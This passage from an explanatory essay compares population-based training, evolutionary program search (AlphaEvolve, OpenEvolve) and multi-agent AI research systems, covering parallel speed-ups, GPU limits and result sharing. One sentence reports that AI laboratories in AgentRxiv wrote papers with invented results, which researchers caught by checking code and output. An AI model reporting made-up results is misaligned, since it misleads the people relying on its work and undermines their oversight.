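Longer runs make the fault worse. In one of Doulazmi and colleagues' simulated-robot tasks, PBT led random search by 3,822 points to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, PBT had improved only to 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. PBT finished behind on four of the five tasks, including some where it had led early in training.

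Greedy selection also reduces variety. In the original image-generation and Atari experiments, every network alive at the end descended from a single starting network. Several lines survived for a long time before one took over, so the population did explore alternatives. But if the winning line is in a poor region, copying leaves no network outside it. Doulazmi and colleagues found that this can happen even when all settings are fixed and only weights are copied.

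One fix is to let part of the population ignore short-term results. Doulazmi and colleagues divided 32 networks into four groups of eight, which decided what to copy every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. A group can copy both weights and settings from a slower group but only weights from a faster one, which protects it from settings that look good only in the short run. This version beat both PBT and random search on all five tasks after a billion steps, and reached 9,545 on the task where PBT had stopped at 3,870.

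Dalibard and Jaderberg try to predict long-term success instead. In their version, FIRE PBT, one group selects networks by current score as usual. Other groups select networks that improve quickly when they switch to the settings of the next group in the chain. Separate workers measure this by copying a network and training the copy for a while. With 50 workers, 18 of which only ran these tests, the schedules found this way reached 76.5% on ImageNet, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. Smaller versions with 36 and 22 workers reached 76.4% and 76.0%, so adding workers helped only slightly, perhaps because all three results were close to the hand-tuned one.

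Another weakness of PBT is that it changes settings at random. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) replaces the random change with a statistical model. Its method, PB2, records which settings led to which improvements and chooses new settings that look promising or whose effects are uncertain. When it chooses for several networks at once, it considers the settings about to be tested on the others, so the networks are less likely to repeat each other's experiments.

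This matters most for small populations. With four networks, ordinary PBT did worse than random search on three of four control tasks, while PB2 beat PBT on three of the four. On a walking task, PB2 with four networks scored 276, about the same as PBT with eight (277), and with 16 networks both solved the task. Better use of past results can therefore replace some members of a population. But PB2 is still greedy, and Doulazmi and colleagues found that it too fell behind random search with 32 networks and long training.

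A language model can make the choice instead. In *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent examines the training curves of earlier runs, picks a saved checkpoint to continue from, and changes several settings together. For example, it might raise the learning rate to escape a plateau while strengthening the penalty that keeps training stable. A second agent checks each run every 15 minutes and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best so far; it stopped 62% of runs early. On four language-model training tasks, the system beat random search with comparable compute, for instance by 58.5% to 55.8% on science questions.

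Fang and colleagues also limit greedy search by requiring the system to make at least one fresh start for every five continuations. This rule did not affect the main results, because the starting settings were already good. When the researchers deliberately began with a poor setting, the rule raised the final score from 51.5% to 56.1%.

### Evolving programs on separate islands

The same idea works when the members of the population are computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) stores many candidate programs with their scores. It repeatedly selects some of the better ones, has a language model write modified versions, runs these, and saves the results. The program replaces the network's weights, and the language model's edit replaces the random change to the settings.

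Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it in several. The programs it produced usually searched for a solution rather than writing one down directly, and each new program had a fixed time to improve the best solution so far. Programs that searched widely tended to do best early, and those that made fine adjustments later. The final result often came from a chain of specialised programs, much as a PBT network comes from a schedule of settings.

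The researchers also varied the number of parallel threads on one problem from 2 to 20. Runs with 20 threads passed the previous record much sooner than runs with 2, but they needed more language-model calls to do it. Since calls per hour rise roughly in proportion to the number of threads, ten times as many threads made the search less than ten times as fast, even though the threads could build on each other's best solutions.

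Like PBT, a program search can become greedy, with descendants of one early success crowding out everything else. A common remedy is to divide the population into islands. AlphaEvolve uses islands, but few details are public. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), an open-source version called OpenEvolve keeps each new program on its parent's island. Within an island, it groups programs by features such as complexity, and a new program replaces an existing one only if it belongs to the same group and scores higher. An unusual program can therefore survive without beating the best program overall. The best programs occasionally migrate to other islands.

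Some evidence suggests that islands help. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that invents input features for prediction models, and found that merging the islands into one pool hurt results more than removing any other component. A few types of feature came to dominate the single pool. But complete isolation also hurts results. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied the share of new programs that drew on more than one island, and results improved steadily as that share rose from zero to one half, the highest value tested.

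The best number of islands depends on the budget and the task. With a fixed budget, more islands mean fewer improvements on each. *LLEMA* (2025), a search for new materials, split 250 rounds evenly among 1, 5 or 10 islands. One island limited exploration, while ten left few rounds to refine any idea. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), two islands did better than five at packing circles into a square. Five did better than two on a signal-processing problem, but by less than the variation between runs.

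### Evolutionary search on the speedrun

Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, applied this kind of search to the NanoGPT speedrun. They started from the August 2025 record program, which trained in 175.2 seconds, and used a modified OpenEvolve with islands and migration. OpenAI's o3 wrote ten new programs in each of 90 rounds, about 900 in all. The best finished in 172.68 seconds, 1.4% faster. Its main change was to store some large matrices at lower numerical precision. Shorter, 50-round searches with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reached between 173.3 and 174.8 seconds.

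For the first 20 rounds, the model edited programs directly. After that, it had to describe a new idea in words before writing the code. Many more of the programs then failed, but the ones that worked were better, and the record came from this phase. A higher failure rate is acceptable in a population because one success is enough. The system also tested each program briefly and let the model fix errors before using GPU time on a full run.

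These results show that the method can improve an expert program, but not that a population was necessary, because Jin and colleagues did not give a single agent the same number of training runs. The fastest of several hundred timings is also likely to be somewhat lucky, so small gains need to be timed again, as they did in METR's test.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a score for selection. Jin and colleagues ranked programs by average time per training step multiplied by final loss, with lower values better, rather than by the time taken to reach the contest's target loss of 3.28. A program that was 5% faster per step than the record holder but ended at a loss of 3.40 would rank above it, despite failing the contest. Such a score lets the search build on programs that almost work, but it can also direct effort towards programs that will never reach the target.

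### What carries over to research agents

Copying, the most useful feature of population-based training, carries over completely to AI agents, which can duplicate each other's work exactly and with almost no effort. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), every candidate program is a branch in a version-control system, and each agent starts with its own copy of the branch it has to improve. Human research groups, by contrast, often spend weeks reproducing another group's result before they can build on it. An agent could also copy another agent's full record of past attempts, but this may be unwise, since the agents Tan and colleagues tested made more progress after losing their histories.

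Selecting by score also carries over to research tasks that have a score, such as the speedrun and Karpathy's autoresearch. It is less dependable for other tasks. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when a problem had no score that improved smoothly as solutions got closer to the goal.

Research agents seldom have a reliable early score. An agent tuning an existing optimizer may show gains within an hour, while one building a new optimizer may be behind for days. A population that copied the leader every hour would abandon the second project, just as PBT abandons high learning rates. Prime Intellect took a milder form of this risk when, after about a day, it chose which runs to continue. The score from a finished experiment can have the same problem. Autoresearch's five-minute training runs favour changes that speed up early training, whether or not they help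 in a longer run.

PBT also relies on its members being comparable. They all do the same task, and they have usually trained for the same number of steps when the algorithm ranks them. Dalibard and Jaderberg were stricter and compared rates of improvement only between networks with similar scores and settings. But research agents may be working on different questions or be at different stages of the same one. If one agent has improved the training data and another the optimizer, it makes little sense to discard the weaker result, since the two changes may be useful together. PBT cannot combine them, because a network that copies another loses everything it had learned. A language model can read both programs and try to use parts of each. Jin and colleagues already showed their model several high-scoring programs and several others whenever it wrote a new one.

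## Research steps that cannot run at the same time

Training 80 networks in parallel takes as long as training one, because each update to a network starts from the weights that the previous update produced. Extra GPUs can make each update faster, but they cannot run two updates of the same network at the same time. On the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a network in fewer updates.

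Experiments form chains too, because an agent often needs one result before it knows what to test next. A project's serial depth is the number of steps in its longest chain, where each step must wait for the one before. Serial depth sets a minimum time for the project that extra agents cannot reduce.

The chain of experiments that must run in order can be much shorter than the whole project. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. If each improvement depended only on the earlier ones, the chain was 20 experiments long and would have taken about two hours at six minutes per experiment. A population large enough to find each improvement in a single round of experiments could then have finished about 24 times as fast. The real chain was probably longer, since the agent could also learn from its failures what to try next.

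### Amdahl's law

Suppose one agent needs T hours for a project, and a fraction s of that time goes to steps that must run one at a time. These serial steps take sT hours however many agents there are. At best, N agents divide the remaining work equally and finish it in (1 − s)T/N hours. The project then takes T(s + (1 − s)/N) hours, and the wall-clock speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967.

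For a 160-hour project with 20% serial work, the law gives these times:

| Agents | Serial work | Divisible work | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 hours | 128 hours | 160 hours | 1 |
| 4 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours | 2.5 |
| 16 | 32 hours | 8 hours | 40 hours | 4 |
| 64 | 32 hours | 2 hours | 34 hours | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | 32 hours | 0 hours | 32 hours | 5 |

Sixteen agents take 40 hours, of which 32 go to serial steps that more agents cannot shorten. Going from 16 agents to 64 saves only six hours. Halving the time for the serial steps would save 16 hours, so at this point a laboratory gains more from faster agents or shorter experiments than from a larger population.

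The law assumes that the other agents sit idle during the serial steps. If they can do the divisible work in the meantime, 16 agents might need only 32 hours. If no agent sits idle when there is a step it could start, the project takes between 32 and 40 hours.

A laboratory might also use its 16 agents to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. In 160 hours, they could complete the 32 hours of serial work and 2,048 hours of divisible work, 16 times the divisible work one agent could do in that time. They would explore far more alternatives, but their longest chain of discoveries would be no longer than one agent's.

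### When the GPUs are full

Agents that run experiments also share hardware. Suppose a laboratory has 64 GPUs and each experiment occupies one GPU for two hours. The laboratory can then complete 32 experiments an hour. If each agent proposes two experiments an hour, 16 agents are enough to keep all the GPUs busy. With 32 agents, 64 experiments are proposed every hour, twice as many as the GPUs can run. After eight hours, 256 experiments are waiting, which is another eight hours of work for the GPUs.

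In general, if N agents each propose r experiments an hour and each experiment takes h GPU-hours on a pool of G GPUs, the number of experiments completed per hour is the smaller of N·r and G/h. Two GPU-hours per experiment is realistic, since the training runs in Prime Intellect's May test averaged 1.4. Once all the GPUs are busy, more agents can help only by choosing better experiments, finding ways to run them in fewer GPU-hours, or doing work that needs no GPU.

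Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Naam treats this as a sign of diminishing returns to AI activity. A shortage of GPUs could also explain the gap, but so could larger experiments, or agents that spend most of their tokens on other work.

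### Chai's simulation of dependent steps

Amdahl's law divides a project into a serial part and a divisible part, but the steps in most research depend on each other in more complicated ways. In September 2026, Chai simulated research as a graph in which each step is a recipe for training a model. The first step is a baseline recipe, and every later step is a variant of an earlier one. Nearly half of the variants also merge changes from other steps. A step can start only after every step it builds on has finished.

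A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step's value is the value of its best parent plus a random change. About five in six steps near the baseline improve on their best parent, but only about one in three does in the deepest layer. Later steps take longer, and the deepest take ten times as long as the first. Chai fitted the pattern of connections to two real projects, one searching for a way to train language models and the other for a way to train image generators.

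With these settings, one agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time to finish every step in a typical graph. A chain from the baseline to the deepest layer takes about 94 units, so even unlimited agents could finish the graph only about 32 times as fast.

Extra agents affect coverage (the share of steps finished) and the best score differently. Any finished step raises coverage, and most steps are fairly close to the baseline. In a 17-layer graph, the first 11 layers contain about nine-tenths of the steps, and unlimited agents could finish them in about 42 units. But the best recipe in the real language-model project was 94% of the way down that project's graph. No population could get that deep in the 17-layer graph in less than about 84 units, about twice as long as those first 11 layers would take.

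A population can also raise the best score by starting several independent projects. In the simulation, the best recipe in a typical graph scores 0.83 on Chai's scale, but about one graph in six has a recipe that scores at least 0.95. Ten independent projects would have an 84% chance of including at least one such graph. Agents would still have to work through the whole chain of steps to reach that recipe.

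Real agents can start a step early by guessing how the steps before it will turn out, which the simulated agents cannot do. If two changes to a model look promising, an agent with enough GPUs can test each change alone and the two combined, all at the same time, so it gets the combined result without waiting for the separate ones. The drawback is that some of these experiments will turn out to have been pointless.

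### One agent with 16 GPUs

In SkyPilot's test of autoresearch, a single agent with 16 GPUs ran waves of 10 to 13 experiments at once instead of trying one change at a time. A wave could test every combination of three values of one setting and four values of another. Those 12 experiments would take over an hour on one GPU, but about six minutes on 16. Testing combinations also reveals when one setting works well only with a particular value of another, which an agent changing one thing at a time can miss.

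But grids like this quickly become too large. Three values for each of two settings make nine combinations, while three values for each of five settings make 243. The agent therefore still had to work in stages, each starting from the best result of the one before:

| Experiments | What the agent changed | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Batch size, learning rates and other settings | 1.003 → 0.981 |
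| 200 to 420 | Width of the model | 0.981 → 0.977 |
| 420 to 560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.977 → 0.975 |
| 560 to 700 | Optimizer | 0.975 → 0.974 |
| 700 to 910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | Almost no change |

The third stage could not begin until the agent had found the best width. Most of the improvement came in the first stage, and the last 210 experiments added almost nothing. SkyPilot concluded that further progress would need longer training runs or new ideas about the model's design.

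Some of the later gains may come from hardware. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s, which completed about 9% more training steps in the five minutes. The same settings scored about 0.005 better on an H200, a bigger difference than the whole gain from widening the model, and the 0.975 in the table comes from an H200. The agent noticed the difference without prompting and began screening ideas on the H100s and repeating the best two or three on the H200s. This added a serial step, but it caught settings that beat the alternatives on an H100 and lost to them on an H200.

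The throughput figures help distinguish between the gain from adding GPUs and any further gain from adding agents. One GPU completes about ten experiments an hour, so 16 fully occupied GPUs would complete about 160. The single agent completed about 90. Crashed runs and idle GPUs must account for the difference, and a larger team of agents might have recovered some of it. Even a perfect team would have run only 1.8 times as many experiments, so any larger gain would have had to come from choosing better experiments.

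The number of agents needed to keep a pool of GPUs busy therefore depends on how much work each experiment takes to prepare. Changing a few numbers takes seconds, and at 90 experiments an hour, SkyPilot's agent could have kept almost three of the hypothetical 64-GPU pools busy. Implementing a new optimizer might take an agent an hour or more, so keeping just one of those pools busy could require many agents.

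### Eight agents with a GPU each

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) increased the numbers of agents and GPUs together. Their system, built at Meta, gives each agent its own H200 GPU. A central program keeps a list of solutions and their scores. Whenever an agent becomes free, the program sends it a solution to improve, usually one of the best so far. Occasionally it sends two solutions to combine.

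The agents work asynchronously, so none waits for the others to finish. This saves time because experiments vary so much in length. Suppose seven agents have one-hour experiments and the eighth has a nine-hour one. If all eight had to finish before the next round could start, they would complete eight experiments in nine hours. If the seven could keep starting new one-hour experiments instead, the group would complete 64. The drawback is that an agent may start work just before another agent's useful result comes in.

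The researchers tested the system on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, using Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scores are average percentile ranks, so a score of 76 means the system would have beaten about 76% of the entrants.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents, 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents, 8 GPUs, always starting from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

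Four agents did as well in three hours as one agent in 24, an eightfold wall-clock speed-up. Eight agents did slightly better than four at first, but the difference had disappeared by 24 hours. After three days, eight agents that always started from scratch were hardly ahead of one agent that had built on its own earlier work, which shows why chains of improvements matter.

An eightfold speed-up from four agents is surprising because it means the population used less GPU time as well as less wall-clock time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared eight agents with one at equal GPU-hours. The eight led by 3.1 points after 24 GPU-hours and by 7.5 after 144. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller lead could be due to chance. The researchers think the population was less likely to get stuck because several agents were improving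 the same solution in different ways.

But one agent could copy this behaviour by doing the eight agents' jobs in turn. If it does worse with the same GPU time, the cause must be its search strategy, perhaps because it settles too early on the best solution so far. A single-agent baseline with a broader search might match the eight agents' results with the same GPU time, though it would still take much longer to finish.

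To predict the score from the number of agents N and the time t in hours, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted the formula

P = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1),

with logarithms to base 10. For a fixed number of GPU-hours, g is greatest when 2.631t equals 4.854N, so the best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget. With four times as many GPU-hours, a laboratory should use twice as many agents for twice as long. For 576 GPU-hours, which is what eight agents use in 72 hours, the formula predicts:

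| Agents | Hours | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 70 |
| 8 | 72 | 78 |
| 18 | 32 | 79 |
| 64 | 9 | 77 |

This would be an excellent result for populations, because 64 agents would almost match the score of eight agents in an eighth of the time. But the researchers never tested more than eight agents, and the formula doesn't account for steps that must run in sequence. Under the formula, a large enough population could approach a perfect score in one minute. The system lets a single run of a program last up to nine hours, so on the slowest tasks the 64 agents might each finish only one experiment and have no time to build on any result.

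The best number of agents also depends on the model. For 576 GPU-hours, it fell from 18 to eight when the researchers refitted the formula for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why some tasks divide better than others

How much a population gains depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study tested 260 combinations of task, model and team, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

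On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents. One agent could examine revenue while others looked at costs or competitors, as Kim and Liu (2026) explain in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of an earlier version of the study. On web browsing, teams whose members talked directly to each other scored only 9.2% higher than single agents. On PlanCraft, a game-planning test in which each move depends on the ones before, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent.

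Amdahl's law does not predict such losses, since it implies only that extra agents cannot speed up serial work. The losses arose because the teams had no larger token budget than the single agent. Each member had only a share of the tokens and spent some on messages, which left too few for planning. A laboratory that gave every extra agent its own budget might avoid much of the loss, though it would pay for agents that contributed little.

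Teams also stopped helping on tasks where a single agent was already more than about 45% accurate. The stronger models of late 2026 exceed this level on many more tasks, so teams could help on fewer tasks. Kim and Liu nevertheless argue that better models increase the need for teams, provided the team's structure suits the task.

Dividing work can also let mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues estimated that agents that worked separately and had their answers combined at the end amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that could catch mistakes. In machine-learning research, re-running an experiment can catch some of these mistakes, as long as the score measures what the laboratory wants.

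The study's statistical model used features of the task and the team to predict the best arrangement, and was right for 87% of the task set-ups held back for testing. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in team performance, and none of the six sets of tasks was machine-learning research. Research on a training recipe would probably fall between the extremes, because agents can test many changes separately but have to wait for results before building on them.

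OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a biology project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which the work divided almost perfectly. Researchers had already disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes in the brains of mice and recorded the effects in more than 7.7 million cells. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents connected these effects with the scientific literature in 32 minutes. Agents could study different genes without waiting for each other or for new experiments.

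The researchers estimated from assumed reading times that a person would need between several months and a year. A comparison with one agent is more useful here. If every agent worked for the full 32 minutes, one agent doing all the work in sequence would need about 43 days. The real speed-up was probably smaller, because some agents must have finished early.

Experts also compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one from the population and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the population's report in 45 of 60 judgments and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. These judgments do not show whether the explanations were correct. In the largest job, the population cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, though the single agent might have found far more if it had been made to work through the genes one by one.

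The leads still need laboratory tests. One connects disruption of the gene Dctn1 with increased activity in genes that help make cholesterol, and raises the possibility of a link to neurodegeneration. If testing such a lead took three months, cutting the analysis from 43 days to 32 minutes would shorten the whole project by only about a third.

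## Sharing results among agents and what it adds over one agent

In the mouse-brain project, each agent could study its own gene without knowing what the others had found. But agents that improve a training program can benefit from each other's results. If one of them discovers that smaller batches help, the others should adopt the change, retune their own settings around it and stop testing it themselves. They can do this only if they learn of the discovery, and every agent that reads about it uses tokens.

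### What agents share and what reading it costs

Agents share the least information when they share only a leaderboard. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, had two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, design systems that detect collisions in dashcam videos. Before each round of proposals, both agents read a list of the 20 best systems so far, with their scores and main settings. The list stays this short even after 10,000 experiments. But it records only successes, so an agent cannot tell an idea that failed from one that nobody tried. Li therefore added counts of the components in recent experiments and short summaries of the last ten failed runs.

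A log of every experiment fills the gap more completely. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of nine agents that records each experiment's outcome, change in score and training details. The team also keeps lists of dead ends and why each one failed. In one run, halving the batch (the amount of text used for each update of the model) gave the largest improvement, but halving it again made the score worse because the updates became too noisy. An agent that reads both entries knows to halve the batch once but not twice. Because the log keeps growing, agents first look at a list of file names, dates and authors, then open only the files they need.

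*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Sakana AI in which several parallel workers share distilled conclusions instead. Each worker proposes an idea, tests it, and publishes its conclusions, which the others read at the start of their next cycle. The detailed logs and programs stay with the worker that produced them. At regular intervals, the system can archive and clear the shared memory, keeping only the best program, so that old conclusions do not bias new ideas. Clearing the memory could well help, since the agents that Tan and colleagues tested made more progress after losing their histories.

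In a forum, agents exchange arguments as well as results. The agents in AutoScientists post proposals before running them, and the others can criticise a proposal or point out that it repeats earlier work. If a team makes no progress in about ten experiments, the agents reopen the discussion and may form new teams. This discussion uses tokens before any training starts. But experiments made up most of the cost in METR's speedrun tests, and at those prices a few thousand tokens of criticism are worth the cost if they prevent a pointless run.

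In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), groups of agents called laboratories write a paper about each finished project and upload it to a preprint server. Before starting a new project, a laboratory searches the server for papers with similar content and reads five of them. A paper explains far more than a log entry but takes longer to appear. Papers took about 1.4 hours on average to produce, and in that time another laboratory could unknowingly begin the same project.

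With a common code base, agents share the improved program itself. AutoScientists keeps one current best program, and every new experiment modifies it, so an agent can benefit from an earlier improvement without reading how it was found. But a false improvement also spreads to every agent. Gao and colleagues therefore accept a change immediately only if the gain is more than twice the usual variation between repeated runs. For smaller gains, they first repeat the experiment with a different random seed.

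How much an agent has to read can vary widely with how results are shared. In an invented example, ten agents have completed 1,000 experiments. A log entry takes 100 tokens to read, a forum post 300, a page of conclusions 500, and a full paper or training program 10,000.

| What the agents share | What each agent reads before its next experiment | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | The 20 best entries | 2,000 |
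| Distilled conclusions | One page from each of the nine other agents | 4,500 |
| Forum | Two new posts from each of the nine other agents | 5,400 |
| Common code base | The current best program | 10,000 |
| Preprint server | Five papers | 50,000 |
| Full log | All 1,000 entries | 100,000 |

If an experiment otherwise uses 50,000 tokens, reading the leaderboard adds 4% to its token use, while reading the whole log triples it. An agent that read the log so far before each of the 1,000 experiments would have used about 50 million tokens on reading, as many as on all the other work. A large population therefore needs some way to select or summarise what is in the log, which may leave out information that another agent needs.

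### Laboratories that read papers

Schmidgall and Moor tested how much access to earlier papers helps. Their AI laboratories ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and looked for prompting methods that would help a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, solve MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of them without any special method. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, reading five of its own earlier papers and five from outside before each one. With its best method, GPT-4o mini solved 78.2%. When the researchers removed the laboratory's own papers but kept the outside ones, progress nearly stopped after about ten papers, and GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% with the best method.

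This comparison isolates the effect of access to past results fairly well, because the model, the task and the number of papers stayed the same, although the laboratory with access had more to read and so used somewhat more tokens. Because it was reading its own work, the result shows the value of a memory, which a single agent with a log already has. It doesn't show whether other agents would add anything.

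Schmidgall and Moor ran three laboratories at the same time. Each wrote 40 papers and could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. The three reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the laboratory working alone had needed 23. The count of seven appears to be per laboratory, which would make about 21 papers in total. If so, the three laboratories needed almost as many papers as the single one but finished sooner. At average prices and running times, they would have taken about 9.5 hours and cost $49, compared with 29 hours and $53 for the single laboratory.

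Further progress was much more expensive. By the end, the three laboratories had written 120 papers for $280, and their best method solved 79.8% of the problems. The single laboratory had reached 78.2% with 40 papers for $92. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is eight problems out of 500, and part of it may be luck. The laboratories chose their best method on the same 500 problems that produced the reported score, so writing more papers gave them more chances of a lucky score.

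Comparing the three collaborating laboratories with three that work alone separates the effect of sharing from the effect of having two extra laboratories. Schmidgall and Moor ran three more solitary laboratories, which averaged 77.4%. The collaborating ones averaged 78.7% and cost about the same per laboratory. Reading each other's papers as well as their own thus added about 1.3 points, or six or seven problems. With only three laboratories in each group, this is weak evidence of a small gain.

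The laboratories also needed human help. Some papers reported invented results, so the researchers checked the code and its output before recording any score.

### Team structure, mixed models and search area

Several other studies can inform how a population should share results, but they do not measure what sharing adds. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on a version of Karpathy's autoresearch adapted to a smaller GPU. All three kept the same kind of memory file, which listed changes that had helped, failed or caused crashes.

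In the simplest arrangement, one agent proposed and tested one change per round. In another, three subagents each independently proposed a change to the current program. If more than one change helped, a coordinator tried to merge them, and the system kept the merged version only if it beat the best single change. In the expert team, specialists in architecture, optimisation and efficiency took turns editing one program. Each specialist saw the earlier edits and the reasons for them, and the system trained the program only after six turns.

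With five-minute training runs, the subagents made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the expert team made three. The single agent made improvements at first but soon stopped. But a round with subagents could include four training runs, one for each proposal and one for the merged version, while a round with the team normally included one. Seven improvements from up to 200 runs are not clearly better than three from about 50. The extra runs would also take more time in a laboratory with only one GPU.

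The subagents kept returning to the same setting, and over many rounds shrank one part of the network from 4 to 0.75 times its base width. The experts more often changed several things together, such as the attention pattern and the learning-rate schedule, though their programs also crashed more often because one expert's edit could be incompatible with another's. This suggests that discussion before an experiment encourages larger changes. Every arrangement had the shared memory, so the study cannot show how much the memory helped.

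Li's dashcam experiment was much larger. The two agents completed 10,469 experiments on 16 H100 GPUs over 27 days. They usually proposed three to five designs at a time, and a program then generated variants of the promising ones. A filter removed near-duplicates before they reached a GPU.

The agents' design choices became more alike over time. On a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 0.69 (no overlap), the difference between them peaked at 0.48 and later fell to about 0.13. Li attributes this to the leaderboard, which led both agents to the same successful video model. Converging may be a sensible response to good evidence, but it reduces the variety that a second model was supposed to bring. The figures are uncertain because 78% of the experiments had no reliable record of which agent proposed them.

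Claude proposed the best system. Gemini contributed 43% of the experiments with a known author and may have helped rule out poor designs, but Li did not run either agent alone. Li did compare the agents with random search, and after 50 experiments the agents' best score was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. However, Li started counting the agents' experiments at the last of several bug fixes, when they could already draw on more than 7,000 earlier experiments. Their lead therefore reflects both the models' knowledge and weeks of recorded results, and it doesn't show whether two agents are better than one.

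Those records were also unreliable. One bug caused the system to score 8,730 experiments on the wrong data, and others made it ignore settings the agents had chosen. Neither agent noticed these bugs, and people had to find them. When several agents rely on one leaderboard, a fault in the scoring misleads all of them.

The Agentic Scientist has produced strong results, but they reflect the whole system. Its largest comparison covers 70 research projects on five tasks and varies the language model and the coding tool but not how workers share results. In another test, Lange and colleagues gave the system 40 cycles to improve a method for storing facts from long documents in a model's weights. Runs with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol came close to a perfect score, while a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed below 50%. The coding tools also differed, but the size of the gap suggests that shared conclusions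 cannot make up for a weaker model.

Anthropic compared 45 coordinating agents with independent agents in a search for software security flaws. The two groups found similar numbers of flaws per token once Anthropic matched the area they searched. Their total numbers of flaws differed greatly, but the groups had searched different areas, so a raw total can be very misleading about what coordination adds. Searching for flaws is also more like the mouse-brain project than like improving a training program, since finding a flaw in one part of the software may do little to help an agent examining another part.

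### AutoScientists against one agent

Gao and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between a sharing population and a single agent. Their team of agents has three analysts, which study the log and propose experiments, and six experiment agents, which run them. The single-agent baseline was autoresearch. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers compared them after equal numbers of five-minute training runs. The agent team used more tokens, but less than ten times as many.

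Starting from the original autoresearch program, the team lowered the score from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent took 65. This comparison is based on only one run on each side, and the team needed more experiments in three further runs. Two of them reached about 0.978 after 54 and about 48 experiments, and the third had not reached it when it stopped after 64. The single agent also eventually caught up, finishing at 0.9773 after 83 experiments, against 0.9777 for the team after 71. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeats of the same training run.

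The team did much better than the single agent once the easy improvements were gone. The researchers gave the team and the single agent the same list of dead ends and a program that the team had already improved to 0.9777. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the score to 0.9730. The single agent accepted none in 100, and its best attempt scored 0.9783. One of the team's seven only corrected the starting score, so the final score is a better measure than the number of accepted improvements. The team's improvement of 0.0047 is about seven times the usual variation between repeated training runs.

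The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. It never proposed the team's first successful change, which concerned the order of two steps in the model's attention mechanism. Since both sides had the list of dead ends, that list cannot explain the difference. The team's advantage must have come from elsewhere, and there are several candidates besides sharing:

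- It used more tokens to think about each experiment.
- Its analysts had to make at least one of every two proposals a bold one, or explain publicly why they could not, and the two proposals had to explore different directions.
- Its agents started a fresh session for each cycle and read their notes again, while the single agent had instructions to keep going until its time ran out.

A laboratory could give all of these advantages to one agent by letting it think for longer, requiring bold and varied proposals, and restarting it regularly. Gao and colleagues did not test such an agent, so their seven-to-zero result is evidence for their whole system, not specifically for sharing.

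Their protein experiment is smaller but better replicated. The team and the single agent both started from an existing program that predicts how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein to a human receptor. Each did three runs, with equal numbers of experiments. The team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for the single agent's, and the ranges did not overlap. In all three runs, the team found a useful way to transform the measurements before fitting the model, which the single agent never did.

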